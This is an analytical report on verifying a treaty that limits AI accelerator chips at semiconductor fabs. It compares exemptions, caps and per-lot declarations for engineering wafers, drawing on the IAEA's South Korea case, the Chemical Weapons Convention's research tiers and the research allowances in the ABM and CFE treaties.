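South Korean scientists did hide research from inspectors in the case that Baker mentioned. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that in 2000, scientists at the state's atomic research institute used lasers to enrich uranium. They produced only 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of about 10 percent, but some of it reached 77 percent. In 1982, others had dissolved irradiated uranium containing about 0.7 grams of plutonium and tried to separate the two.

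The government told the IAEA about the laser experiments in August 2004, in its first declaration under an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors broader access. It said it had learned of them only that June. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that the research institute thought it could conceal such a small amount. South Korea had refused two IAEA requests to visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. It allowed a visit in March 2004 but did not let inspectors take samples.

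South Korean scientists used exempted depleted uranium in preparatory tests between 1993 and 1996, and the IAEA concluded that South Korea should have reported this use. The enrichment itself used uranium metal that South Korea had never declared. An exemption can thus give scientists a legitimate stock for the early stages of a project, even if they need a different source later.

The plutonium experiment also depended on a false scrap entry. South Korea listed the uranium assembly as still in the reactor after scientists had begun to dissolve it, then in 1983 reported it as an unirradiated discard. Inspectors found two suspicious particles in samples from the laboratory in 1997, but South Korea did not admit the experiment until March 2004, nearly 22 years after it took place.

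Inspectors would have less help of this kind in a fab. Plutonium stands out in a laboratory that has declared none, but a secret accelerator lot uses the same chemicals and machines as thousands of legal wafers. Inspectors would depend on scanner logs, wafer numbers and later packaging records, most of which the fab controls.

The IAEA (2004) board considered the failure to report a serious concern but noted that the quantities were not significant. The enriched uranium and plutonium together would have used less than a thousandth of the one-kilogram exemption. The IAEA normally treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, more than 10,000 times the amount in the experiment. By contrast, one good engineering lot could be more than 40 times the MIRI draft's threshold, so under a treaty with such a low threshold, an unreported lot could not be dismissed as too small to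 matter.

### A no-accumulation rule for wafers

Wafers have no equivalent of recombination, because a fab can't turn a finished processor back into blank silicon. A no-accumulation rule would therefore require the fab to destroy working dies after testing or surrender them to inspectors. The rule should cover all complete accelerator dies, including partly faulty ones.

Destruction would be practical for many engineering lots. The fab could test the wafers in a monitored room and cut through every accelerator die before the wafers left. The main weakness is that working dies could sit on a finished wafer for weeks before the test, whereas the product in a recombining cascade never leaves the pipes. Inspectors would need to seal or watch the wafers during those weeks.

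A closer equivalent of the welded pipes would be a mask set without the circuits that connect the processor to high-bandwidth memory. Nobody could turn the resulting dies into normal accelerators, but engineers could still study the transistors, the wiring and the on-chip memory. They would eventually need a complete design to test the memory connection.

The rule would interfere most with work that requires keeping chips intact. In reliability tests, engineers run packaged chips at high temperature and voltage to see how soon they fail. A common industry standard calls for testing 77 chips from each of three lots for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The total of 231 accelerators is far above the 16 H100-equivalent threshold. Engineers also keep some chips for years to compare them with units that fail in customers' use. Without these tests, a company would have to begin volume production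 without knowing how long its product would last.

Customers would lose the early samples they use to write software, design circuit boards and decide whether to order. Three servers with eight H100s each would already exceed the MIRI threshold. The rule would defeat the purpose of a shuttle run for its customers, and would also make engineering samples from a fab like D2 illegal.

A treaty could allow this work by permitting a small reserve of surviving chips. Each chip would have a number, a named holder and a date for its return or destruction, and the treaty would cap the total at any time in H100-equivalents. Chips in reliability tests could stay in a monitored laboratory, where inspectors could count them. Customer samples would be harder to track, so they should make up less of the reserve, and a customer who failed to return one should receive no more.

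## Research allowances in the chemical, anti-missile and conventional forces treaties

A capped reserve of surviving chips would resemble the research allowance in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. States may keep small amounts of nerve agents and similar chemicals for research, within limits on quantity, place and equipment. Two older treaties had simpler rules. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty confined experimental systems to test ranges, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) left research equipment out of its ceilings.

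### Limits for the most dangerous chemicals

The convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes Schedule 1 as the most toxic chemicals with a known history as weapons, plus the key ingredients for the last step in making them. Kelle used to work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention.

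States may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. Part VI of the Verification Annex, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the following limits.

| Place | Purposes | Quantity | Equipment limit | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
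| Whole state | All four | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired per year | None | Through its declared facilities |
| Single small-scale facility | All four | Up to the state's total | Yes | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | None | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | None | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | None | No |

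The one-tonne limit applies both to a state's stock and to what it acquires in a year. A state that made 800 kilograms and used all of it by June could make only 200 kilograms more that year, even though its stock was back at zero.

For each declared facility, the state must give the OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before operations begin, and must give the same notice of planned changes. It also forecasts the facility's production before each year starts. After the year ends, it reports how much of each chemical the facility made, used and stored, including the largest amount in storage at any time.

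Inspectors visit all the declared facilities and monitor them with instruments on site. At the single small-scale facility, they check mainly that the state has declared its quantities correctly and stayed within the one-tonne limit. At the others, they also check that the quantities fit the declared purpose, that nobody diverts Schedule 1 chemicals, and that the facility makes none it hasn't declared.

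States may transfer these chemicals only to other members of the convention, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer. A later addition to the annex lets them notify it as late as the time of transfer for 5 milligrams or less of the toxin saxitoxin, if it is for medical or diagnostic purposes. An AI treaty could treat prototype chips in the same way, so that shuttle customers would not have to wait for their dies but inspectors would still learn where the dies went.

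### Why the convention limits equipment

In the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Vessels larger than 5 litres may hold at most 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up for continuous operation. The annex doesn't explain these limits, but they have two practical advantages over a limit on output alone.

One reason is that an inspector can see and measure a vessel, whereas production records describe what a facility claims to have made. The annex makes this check part of the initial inspection.

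The other is that small vessels slow down a state that breaks the rules. Suppose a facility gets 50 kilograms from each full batch in its 500 litres of vessels. It would need 20 batches to make a tonne, and inspectors may notice the extra activity before it finishes. A plant with a hundred times the volume could make five tonnes in a single batch. The ban on continuous operation matters because vessel volume limits only the size of a batch. A line that took in ingredients and released product without stopping could make much more with the same vessels.

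The convention also considers capacity when it defines a chemical weapons production facility, which states must destroy or convert. The definition, reproduced by India's national authority, NACWC, excludes facilities that could make less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals. It also excludes plants where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product, provided that it makes up no more than 3 percent of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. This second exclusion is a sensible precedent for shuttles, where surplus accelerator dies are a similar by-product.

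The equipment limits have gaps. Vessels of 5 litres or less don't count towards the 500-litre total, so a facility could in principle have any number of them. The facilities limited to 10 kilograms have no vessel limits, and inspectors there rely more on judging whether the quantities make sense.

### The undeclared laboratories

A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not appear in any declaration to the OPCW. Since the 100-gram limit applies to each laboratory separately, ten of them could together make almost a kilogram a year without declaring it. The limit also applies to production rather than stock, so a laboratory that made 90 grams a year and used none would have 900 grams after a decade. These amounts still count toward the one-tonne limit, but the OPCW can't include them in its total because nobody reports them.

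Inspectors and scholars have said little in public about whether 100 grams is the right level. The most relevant comment comes from Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the OPCW in 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. According to the BBC's *Russian spy poisoning*, Üzümcü said that research would need only 5 to 10 grams of the nerve agent. If so, the laboratory limit is 10 to 20 times what a research project requires. But he said this in a newspaper interview, and the OPCW withdrew another figure he gave there, an estimate that the attack involved 50 to 100 grams. According to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW report on amount of nerve agent used in Salisbury* (2018), the organisation said that it could not determine the amount, which was probably in the range of milligrams.

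If the correction is right, a quantity far below 100 grams can be enough for an assassination, though not for a war. Kelle asks whether OPCW members would be willing to develop new tools against the use of chemical agents on individuals. The case is not evidence that the laboratory exemption failed, because the agent was a novichok, and novichoks were not yet on Schedule 1, so the limits for laboratories didn't apply. Britain accused Russia of either using the agent or losing control of it, and Russia denied involvement.

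States added these agents to the list in June 2020, the first change since 1997. OPCW (2020) confirmed that the existing declaration rules would cover them. Until then, they fell only under the convention's general ban on any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. Kelle considers such delays an inherent weakness of lists. A treaty that listed AI accelerators by name would have the same delay with every new prototype, while the MIRI draft's general definition of an AI chip would cover prototypes from the start.

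National law can fill part of the gap. The University of Cambridge's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* warns staff that possessing or using any Schedule 1 chemical in Britain requires a government licence. In the United States, BIS, the bureau that wrote the foundry rule, requires an initial declaration only from facilities that plan to make more than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. A licence helps a government control its own scientists, but it offers other countries little protection if the government itself is breaking the treaty, which is the main concern with hidden accelerators.

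### Fifteen launchers at test ranges

The ABM Treaty limited the weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union could use to shoot down long-range missiles. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, each country could have one deployment area with up to 100 launchers. Under Article IV, in the copy at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the deployment limits did not apply to systems "used for development or testing, and located within current or additionally agreed test ranges", but each side could have at most 15 launchers across all its test ranges.

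A launcher qualified for the allowance only if it was experimental and stood at a permitted test range. Neither side could add a range without the other's agreement. The United States had two ranges, at White Sands in New Mexico and on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific.

Test systems under Article IV were still subject to the treaty's other provisions, such as the ban on developing or testing systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Article II, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, included components "undergoing testing" in the definition of an ABM system. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* also quotes bans on launchers that could fire several interceptors at once and on systems for rapid reloading. Without these bans, 15 launchers could have had the firepower of many more. A limit on research wafers would have similar protection if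 negotiators expressed it in computing capacity.

Each country watched the other with its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaty called national technical means. Launchers are large and stand outdoors, so each side could count them by satellite without entering a test range. Laboratory work was much harder to see. During US ratification, witnesses testified that development began with the first test against a missile or its components in flight, which the other side had some chance of observing.

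Both governments raised complaints and questions in a Standing Consultative Commission, according to Russian Life (2008). One question concerned the word "current". In 1975, the Soviet Union installed an ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, and the United States asked whether this created a new test range. The Soviet side replied that a range had already existed there in 1972. Article IV doesn't name any ranges, so the two sides could not settle the question from the text alone. Negotiators of a wafer treaty could avoid a similar dispute by listing every research line, with its address and floor plan, on the day of signature.

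The United States left the treaty in June 2002, six months after giving notice.

### Tanks used only for research

The CFE Treaty limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. For example, NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each have 20,000 tanks there. Article III, in the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, excluded from these limits equipment that a state used "exclusively for the purposes of research and development", if this was consistent with the state's normal practices, and set no maximum for the excluded equipment.

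The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, a commentary on the treaty, gives an example of the normal-practice condition. If a state had kept about 50 research tanks for years before the treaty and then claimed 500, the other members could consider the new figure a violation. The commentary puts the burden of proof on the state that claims an exception.

The procedure for challenging a claim was slow. States exchanged figures once a year. A state had to explain an unusually high number only if it had reported one in more than two successive exchanges and another member asked. "Unusually high" had no numerical definition. A state could therefore report 500 research tanks twice before the others could demand an explanation under this clause.

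Under the treaty's protocols (FCDO 1993, the British edition), each state reported how many research items it had in each category but did not have to say where they all were. If some were at a declared site, meaning a base with units open to routine inspection, the state had to give the number there and mark the entry "research". However, the state had to give the location of every site that held tanks awaiting disposal.

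A unit that held only research equipment was not itself subject to routine inspection. Inspectors could reach a separate research site through a challenge inspection of an area up to 65 square kilometres, but they could stay at most 24 hours, and the host country could deny them access to sensitive places. Once the states had completed their reductions, a country with 200 units and facilities open to inspection had to accept 30 inspections a year, at most six or seven of them challenge inspections.

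The best-documented dispute over what counted was about who owned the equipment, not about research. After signing the conventional forces treaty, the Soviet Union claimed that the ceilings excluded tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery belonging to its naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and strategic rocket forces. This delayed ratification for several months, until the Soviet Union agreed to stay within the ceilings with most of this equipment included and accepted separate limits for the rocket forces. Because the equipment was the same whichever force owned it, claiming an exemption based on ownership was an attractive way to keep it out of the count.

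Equipment could also leave the treaty account without leaving the country through an honest change of ownership. The British Ministry of Defence (2014) reported that the number of Merlin helicopters within the treaty's scope had fallen from 28 to 17 in a year because the Royal Navy was gradually taking them over. The treaty set no ceiling for this type of helicopter. The ministry also noted that Russian data had been unavailable since Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007.

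### The wafer counterparts

| Treaty | What it counts | Who sets the category | What inspectors can see | Wafer counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals by weight, and vessel volume | The state, within purposes set by the treaty | Equipment, records and stocks, except in small laboratories | Annual quantity and tool capacity |
| ABM Treaty | Launchers at test ranges | Both sides, for any new range | Launchers, by satellite | Named sites |
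| CFE Treaty | Equipment in service | The state | Yearly totals and marked entries | Declared purpose |

An annual limit on quantity would be the easiest of these rules to adapt, and the convention shows why it should come with a limit on stock. It would avoid the weaknesses of D2's ceiling on wafers in process, but on its own it would let a laboratory accumulate many working chips over time.

The convention's yearly forecasts would also suit fabs better than advance notice of each experiment, because a fab could probably estimate its total for the coming year.

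A limit on tool capacity is harder to apply to chipmaking. A chemist can buy a smaller vessel, but a fab can't buy an extreme ultraviolet scanner a hundredth of the usual size. By the earlier estimate, one such scanner could process about 4,300 wafers a month. With a mature process, those wafers could yield 120,000 working H100 dies, so even a limit of one scanner would be very loose. The treaty could limit the scanner's hours instead. A line that ran 100 wafers a month with 20 layers each would need the scanner for about 13 hours a month. Inspectors would then have to trust a meter, because the machine could process far more wafers than the rule allowed.

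Named sites would suit NanoIC and Rapidus's pilot line but would work poorly at D2 or at Intel's development fabs in Oregon, where experiments and products share machines. Satellites would help little at any of these sites because they can't show how many wafers are inside a fab. Inspectors would have to enter the building and watch what leaves it.

A rule based on declared purpose burdens a fab least but is the easiest to abuse. The CFE Treaty's comparison with normal practice could catch a large increase, such as one from 1,000 to 10,000 engineering wafers a month at the imaginary fab, but one additional lot would raise the 1,000-wafer total by only 2.5 percent, well within ordinary variation. A new line such as Rapidus's would have no normal practice to compare with.

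### How much research needs and how much is dangerous

The convention can leave small laboratories undeclared because research needs far less of a chemical than an army does. Üzümcü put the amount needed for research at 5 to 10 grams, while states have declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the convention. Even the one-tonne allowance is tiny by comparison. The exemption looks less safe if the concern is an attack on one or two people, as in Salisbury.

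For AI chips, the size of this gap depends on the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, the 231 chips in a common reliability test would far exceed the threshold, so an undeclared tier large enough for ordinary research would also leave room for a violation. Negotiators could therefore exempt only wafers that can't yield working accelerators.

A treaty that prohibited only training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations would leave much more room. The same 231 chips, if they were H100s, would need about 140 years to reach that limit. Letting each laboratory keep a few dozen accelerators undeclared would then be reasonable, as long as the treaty also limited the number of laboratories. Without that limit, ten thousand laboratories with 30 accelerators each would have 300,000, and a state could later move those chips into one building.

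## Exempt, cap or declare, applied to one model fab

Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, and 2,000 of them are engineering wafers in 80 lots of 25. That 10 percent share matches Rastogi's estimate for D2 and is twice the share in the first section's example. Suppose also that every engineering wafer carries dies like the H100's and that the process has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, so each lot yields about 700 fully working dies.

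Assuming that every engineering wafer carries accelerators gives the largest number of dies that could go unrecorded under each rule, although no real fab would use all its engineering wafers this way.

### Exempting all 80 lots

Under an exemption, the fab reports only the 18,000 wafers that customers ordered. Inspectors compare these with orders, shipping papers and packaging receipts, and engineers work as before. The 80 unreported lots could yield 80 × 700 = 56,000 working dies a month, enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100s in less than two months.

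The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the same lots would yield only about 2,200 fully working dies. If 20 of the 80 lots carried an accelerator through the complete route and the rest carried none, the better process would yield 14,000. But a state that accepted partly disabled dies could get about 84,000 from all 80 lots.

An exemption also doesn't limit experiments to 10 percent of starts. A fab with spare capacity could start 200 more wafers a month, call them experiments and gain another 5,600 dies without cutting any customer's order. Inspectors could still look for the 280,000 memory stacks that 56,000 H100s need, but they would depend almost entirely on memory makers and packaging plants to catch the diversion.

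### Limits on starts, wafers in process or surviving dies

A cap on starts is the simplest to check. The fab marks a number on each blank wafer that enters an experiment and reports the monthly total. Inspectors compare that total with the marked wafers and the purchases of blanks. A cap of 1,000 wafers a month would halve the number of experiments but still allow 28,000 working dies. To keep the number of working dies below 16, the number of H100s in the MIRI draft's threshold, the cap would have to be less than one wafer.

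This kind of cap also counts harmless and risky wafers equally. A blank wafer used to test an etching machine uses up as much of the allowance as a wafer with 28 working accelerators. Ziarnetzky and colleagues assume that each additional engineering lot adds less to a fab's future capacity than the one before. If they are right, the first few cuts to engineering lots would reduce that capacity only slightly, and each later cut would reduce it more.

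Inspectors can check a cap on wafers in process by counting the wafers in the building on the day they visit. Suppose the cap is 8,000 engineering wafers, which allows 2,000 starts a month if every experiment takes 120 days. A fab that gave its experiments priority and finished them in 90 days could start about 2,700 a month under the same cap, enough for 75,000 working dies.

D2's practice of leaving held lots out of the count would weaken the cap further. With 1,000 wafers on hold near the end of their route, the fab would have another 28,000 working dies almost ready. A treaty could prevent this by counting every wafer until it leaves the fab or an inspector certifies its destruction. But then a lot that waits two months for a measurement would block a new experiment for two months. A less strict rule would let the fab move held wafers into a sealed store, where they would not count towards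 the cap. Inspectors would open the seal only if the cap had room for the released wafers.

A cap on surviving dies directly limits the number of accelerators. Suppose the limit is 500 H100-equivalents at any time. Two products in a standard reliability test would use 462, leaving enough for four servers with eight chips each. Engineers could run as many experiments as they liked, as long as the fab destroyed the remaining dies under supervision.

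Such a cap need not reveal the fab's yield. If it covers every complete die, working or not, inspectors don't need the test results. They only have to see that each finished wafer's 63 dies go either into the reserve or into the machine that destroys them.

With only a cap on surviving dies, however, inspectors can't detect a lot that never reaches the destruction room. They could count 500 dies in the reserve and find everything in order while someone carried another 25 wafers out of the building. To notice the loss, they would have to know how many wafers to expect, so the fab has to declare them.

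### What a declaration would contain

If the fab must declare its lots, it makes a separate entry for each of the 80. The table shows a possible entry for an experiment comparing two etching times.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Lot and wafer numbers | Lot E-217, wafers 1 to 25 |
| Owner | Etch development group, with a named engineer |
| Mask set | M-88, one accelerator die per exposure field |
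| Route | Full route, with a longer etch at step 140 for 12 wafers |
| Parent and child lots | No parent; split into lots of 12, 12 and 1, which merged after step 141 |
| Final disposal of wafers | 20 finished, 3 broken, 2 cut up for the microscope |
| Final disposal of dies | Of 1,260 on the finished wafers: 231 in reliability tests, 24 with a customer, 1,005 destroyed |

An inspector can compare the route with the fab's software log and ask the engineer why the experiment needed an accelerator's mask set. The wafer numbers and the list of child lots make it harder to remove a wafer during a split and blame the microscope laboratory for the loss. On a shuttle, the owner field would name the final user of each design.

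Inspectors should check the final disposal field most closely. The fab could provide a destruction certificate for the 1,005 destroyed dies, as Scher and colleagues require for discarded chips in Article V, and keep the fragments of the other five wafers in sealed storage. Article V also prohibits salvaging or reselling components without permission.

Other parts of Article V fit wafers less well. States must update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days. A lot that spends 120 days in a fab would appear in at least one register, but a two-week machine test could start and finish between updates. A continuous log would avoid this gap. The draft also requires 14 days' notice and prior approval before anyone moves AI chips. If the same rule applied to wafers, an engineer who needed an outside laboratory to measure a wafer before the next step would have to wait two weeks. A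 notice at the time of shipment would be enough for samples of a few fragments.

A well-run fab already has most of this information, as D2's paperwork for starting experiments shows. The new work would mainly be recording every wafer's disposal and updating the entry when plans change.

### How many lots inspectors would have to check

Suppose one of the 80 entries is false. For example, the fab may have described accelerator wafers as test patterns, or reported wafers as broken and kept them. An inspector who examines *n* lots at random has an *n*/80 chance of picking the false one, so a 90 percent chance requires 72 inspections.

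If the fab makes one false entry every month, the list for the year contains 960 lots, of which 12 are false. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(948, *n*) / C(960, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* lots from *a*. It reaches 90 percent at 167 inspections, or about 14 a month. Baker uses a simpler formula, which assumes that inspectors might pick the same item twice:

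*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

Here *p* is the desired chance of detection, *M* the number of false items and *N* the total number of items. For the same fab, the formula gives about 183 inspections, slightly more than necessary.

The yearly result is less reassuring than it looks because, with 14 inspections a month, each false lot has only a 17.5 percent chance of being examined. On average, nearly five false lots would go undetected before inspectors caught the first, and together they could contain about 3,300 working dies. A state that needed only one false lot would get it past inspectors more than four times out of five.

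Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to still work under a lower computing threshold, but in the model fab this holds only if inspectors follow every lot. If they only sample lots, they will miss some, and a state needs fewer missed lots for a violation when the threshold is lower. Under the MIRI draft, where one good lot is about 44 times the threshold, inspectors would have to examine nearly every lot that could carry accelerators.

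These calculations also assume that the false lot appears on the list and is still in the building when the inspector asks for it. A lot that the fab never listed would be found only if someone counted the wafers or the scanner's exposures. For lots that have already left, Baker suggests a remedy based on nuclear safeguards. Data centres and storage sites would have to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that operators couldn't always claim that the requested chips had just been shipped. If the model fab kept every completed or discarded engineering lot for a week, about 19 would be available on any day. Baker also recommends random inspections at short notice, which would give the fab less chance to prepare.

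The most doubtful assumption is that inspectors will recognise every accelerator they see. If they recognised only half, they would need about 335 inspections a year instead of 167. If one of a month's 80 lots were false, they could examine all 80 and still have only a 50 percent chance of finding it.

### Recognising an accelerator without seeing its design

Even fabs have struggled to identify controlled chips, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Inspectors with less access would probably do worse, so a treaty should rely on features they can count or measure. Even a complete ban on AI chips would require some monitoring to confirm that fabs made only other kinds of chip, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*.

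**Mask registers.** A fab can't print a design without its masks, which inspectors can number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists masks for extreme ultraviolet scanners, and the blanks for making them, as controlled components. Barcodes or radio tags would help inspectors track them, alongside audits and visits to fabs. The proposal is meant to keep manufacturing parts away from illicit producers, but the same tags could link each mask set to an entry in the wafer account. The register would need to include die size, dies per field and chip type, but not the circuit pattern.

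Inspectors could then compare the register with the scanner logs. A complete wafer needs every layer at least once, so the mask with the fewest exposures sets a limit:

complete wafers ≤ exposures of the least-used mask / exposures per wafer

The table applies this to lot E-217, ignoring the incomplete fields at the edge of each wafer.

| Layer | Exposures | Equivalent wafers |
|---|---|---|
| An early layer | 1,575 | 25 |
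| A middle layer, which engineers repeated on two wafers | 1,701 | 27 |
| The last layer | 1,260 | 20 |

At most 20 complete wafers can exist, which matches the fab's declaration. The comparison also distinguishes repeated steps from hidden wafers, because a repeated step adds exposures to one layer, while a hidden complete wafer adds them to every layer. Its main weakness is that the fab could use a secret second copy of the mask set. TSMC makes its own masks, so inspectors would also have to account for the mask blanks it uses. A counter installed on the scanner by inspectors would be more reliable than the fab's own log.

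An inspector can find the die size by measuring the spacing of the dies on a finished wafer, or by photographing the wafer at a resolution too low to show the wiring. A wafer with 63 very large dies does not match an entry for phone processors. But some server processors and network chips are large too, and an accelerator built from small dies would not stand out. Die size is therefore more useful for choosing which lots to examine than for deciding what they contain.

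*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors review chip designs and test a few randomly chosen chips against them. This method suits finished products but is harder to apply to engineering lots, because engineers may have changed the design on purpose and many of the dies will never be put in a package that lets someone switch them on. The fab would have to register each new version of the masks before using it.

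The comparison can be made without showing the design to a person. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre, jointly verified by the states involved, where computers could check AI work without exposing secrets. A small, jointly verified computer inside a fab could compare a mask file with an approved design and report only whether they matched. Inspectors would still need evidence that the file described the masks in the scanner. The fab's mask inspection machines could provide it, but the inspectors would first have to check that nobody had tampered with those machines.

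Researchers disagree about how ready such checks are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates fab inspections with inventory audits as highly feasible within a year, though it assumes strong political support. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which shares an author with it, gives fab inspections only a medium grade because they would take significant effort to implement. It gives a low grade to confirming that new chips contain required control mechanisms. Checking a secret layout is more like that task than like counting wafers. Harack and colleagues expect that rules for data-centre computations could become verifiable after five years of serious effort, and a layout checker might also take years.

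Wafer numbers, seals and mask tags could start much sooner because they adapt existing tools. All these grades are researchers' estimates, so a trial in one working fab would be sensible before any treaty relied on them.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What the fab reports | What inspectors check | Burden on research | Working dies that could go unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | 18,000 ordered wafers | Orders and shipments | None | 56,000 a month, or more if experiments increase |
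| Cap of 1,000 starts a month | Number of experimental starts | Marked wafers and purchases of blanks | Loss of half the experiments | 28,000 a month |
| Cap of 8,000 wafers in process | Number of experimental wafers in the building | Wafers on the shelves and in sealed stores | Long holds may delay new experiments | 56,000 a month, or 75,000 if wafers move faster |
| Cap of 500 surviving dies | Dies kept and destroyed | The reserve and the destruction room | Fewer chips for tests and customers | 56,000 a month if nobody counts the wafers |
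| Declaration | An entry for each lot | Sampled lots, masks and disposal | More records and a short holding period | 700 for each false lot that inspectors miss |

A declaration gives inspectors by far the best chance of limiting the loss, and it doesn't force the fab to cancel any experiments. Its weakness is that examining 72 lots a month would mean 864 inspections a year at a single fab, many of them of wafers that could never become accelerators.

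### A combined rule

A treaty could reduce that work by treating lots according to what they can produce. The following rule is a reasonable inference from the agreements and regulations described earlier, though none of them contains it.

- The fab makes a full entry for every wafer that follows a complete route on an advanced process.
- For partial-route lots, it reports monthly totals and the last step each type of lot will reach. A wafer that already has transistors on it counts as full-route.
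- For small shuttle seats, it reports each final user's total area and number of dies. Designs on old processes are exempt.
- The state may keep a limited number of accelerator dies from experiments, measured in H100-equivalents, and every other complete accelerator die goes to supervised destruction.

The first two parts follow from the types of engineering lot that Ziarnetzky and colleagues describe. The lighter duties for small quantities resemble the tiers in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the limit on surviving dies adapts the ban on accumulation at Natanz. The rule would largely remove D2's problem with held lots, because it doesn't cap wafers in process and a lot on hold keeps its entry.

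If 20 of the model fab's 80 lots follow a complete route, inspectors would need to examine 18 of them each month for a 90 percent chance of finding a single false one, or 216 a year instead of 864. If the fab falsified one lot every month and inspectors needed to catch only one during the year, 41 inspections would be enough. The reduction is smaller if more lots follow a complete route, so a fab that mainly develops new processors would benefit little.

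A dishonest fab would try to pass off an accelerator lot as a partial-route lot. If it called the lot a machine test, a counter on the scanner could flag the lot at its third visit, since a machine test needs only two. This would happen long before the wafers had working circuits. Lots for developing metal wiring need more visits, so the fab would have to declare a limit for each type of lot.

Shuttle seats would leave a small gap. If the lighter rule applied to users who received no more than 2,500 mm² of advanced silicon a year, each could obtain roughly the area of three H100 dies. Before any losses, fifty users who secretly worked together could collect the area of about 150 dies, more than nine times the MIRI draft's threshold. The fab's report would list their names and totals, but inspectors would have to notice that the users were connected. A treaty with such a low threshold might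 need full entries for any shuttle design described as an accelerator.

The reserve also needs protection, because 500 H100s running at 8-bit precision and half speed could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 23 days. Under the MIRI draft, most of the reserve would therefore have to stay in a monitored laboratory. The limit should apply to the whole state, not per fab, since ten fabs with 500 dies each would have 5,000.

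### Objections on cost, secrecy and false alarms

Fab operators would probably object first to delays. Baker's cost estimates assume that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and he warns that costs could be much higher if they can't. At $17,500 a wafer, the model fab starts about $350 million of wafers a month, so a two-day stoppage would cost around $23 million. The combined rule should avoid stoppages because inspectors would examine most lots in a holding room rather than on the production line.

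However, a week in the holding room lengthens a 120-day experiment by about 6 percent, and engineers often need the results of one lot before they can plan the next. A company that ran three such rounds in a year would lose three weeks. Letting the engineers measure wafers inside the monitored room would remove much of this delay.

The number of visits looks manageable. Weekly visits to 20 advanced fabs would come to 1,040 a year, and Baker puts the IAEA's field inspections at about 2,900 a year. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips, though counting accelerators made on newer processes would add more plants.

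Secrecy is harder to deal with. Even without layouts, a list of experiments is commercially valuable. If a fab suddenly ran 30 lots with changes to the same etching step, a competitor could guess where its process was failing. Replacing the names of steps with code numbers would hide some of this, and inspectors could read the entries on site without taking copies. Governments would have further worries about fabs that also make military chips. Harack and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security. Baker points out that states have accepted inspectors close to sensitive nuclear technology, but that doesn't show that chipmakers would accept them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, so their optimism about tracking chips doesn't answer this objection.

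False alarms could do the most damage to the treaty. If inspectors wrongly suspected 5 percent of the honest lots they examined, 216 inspections a year would produce about 11 false alarms at a fab that never cheated. If a fab diverted one lot a year, inspectors would probably find it, but more than nine in ten of their alarms would be false. Inspectors might then get used to accepting explanations, or a government might treat an engineer's forgotten entry as evidence of a secret programme.

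A treaty could respond to missing wafers without accusing anyone. If an accelerator wafer went missing, all 63 dies on it would count towards the limit on surviving dies until the fab found the wafer or proved it had been destroyed, much as the MIRI draft treats broken chips as functional. This would give the fab a strong reason to keep good records, but it would be harsh on honest mistakes. If the fab lost track of 1 percent of its 500 full-route wafers each month, the first month's five missing wafers would use up 315 of the 500 places in the reserve, and the second month's would put the fab over the limit.
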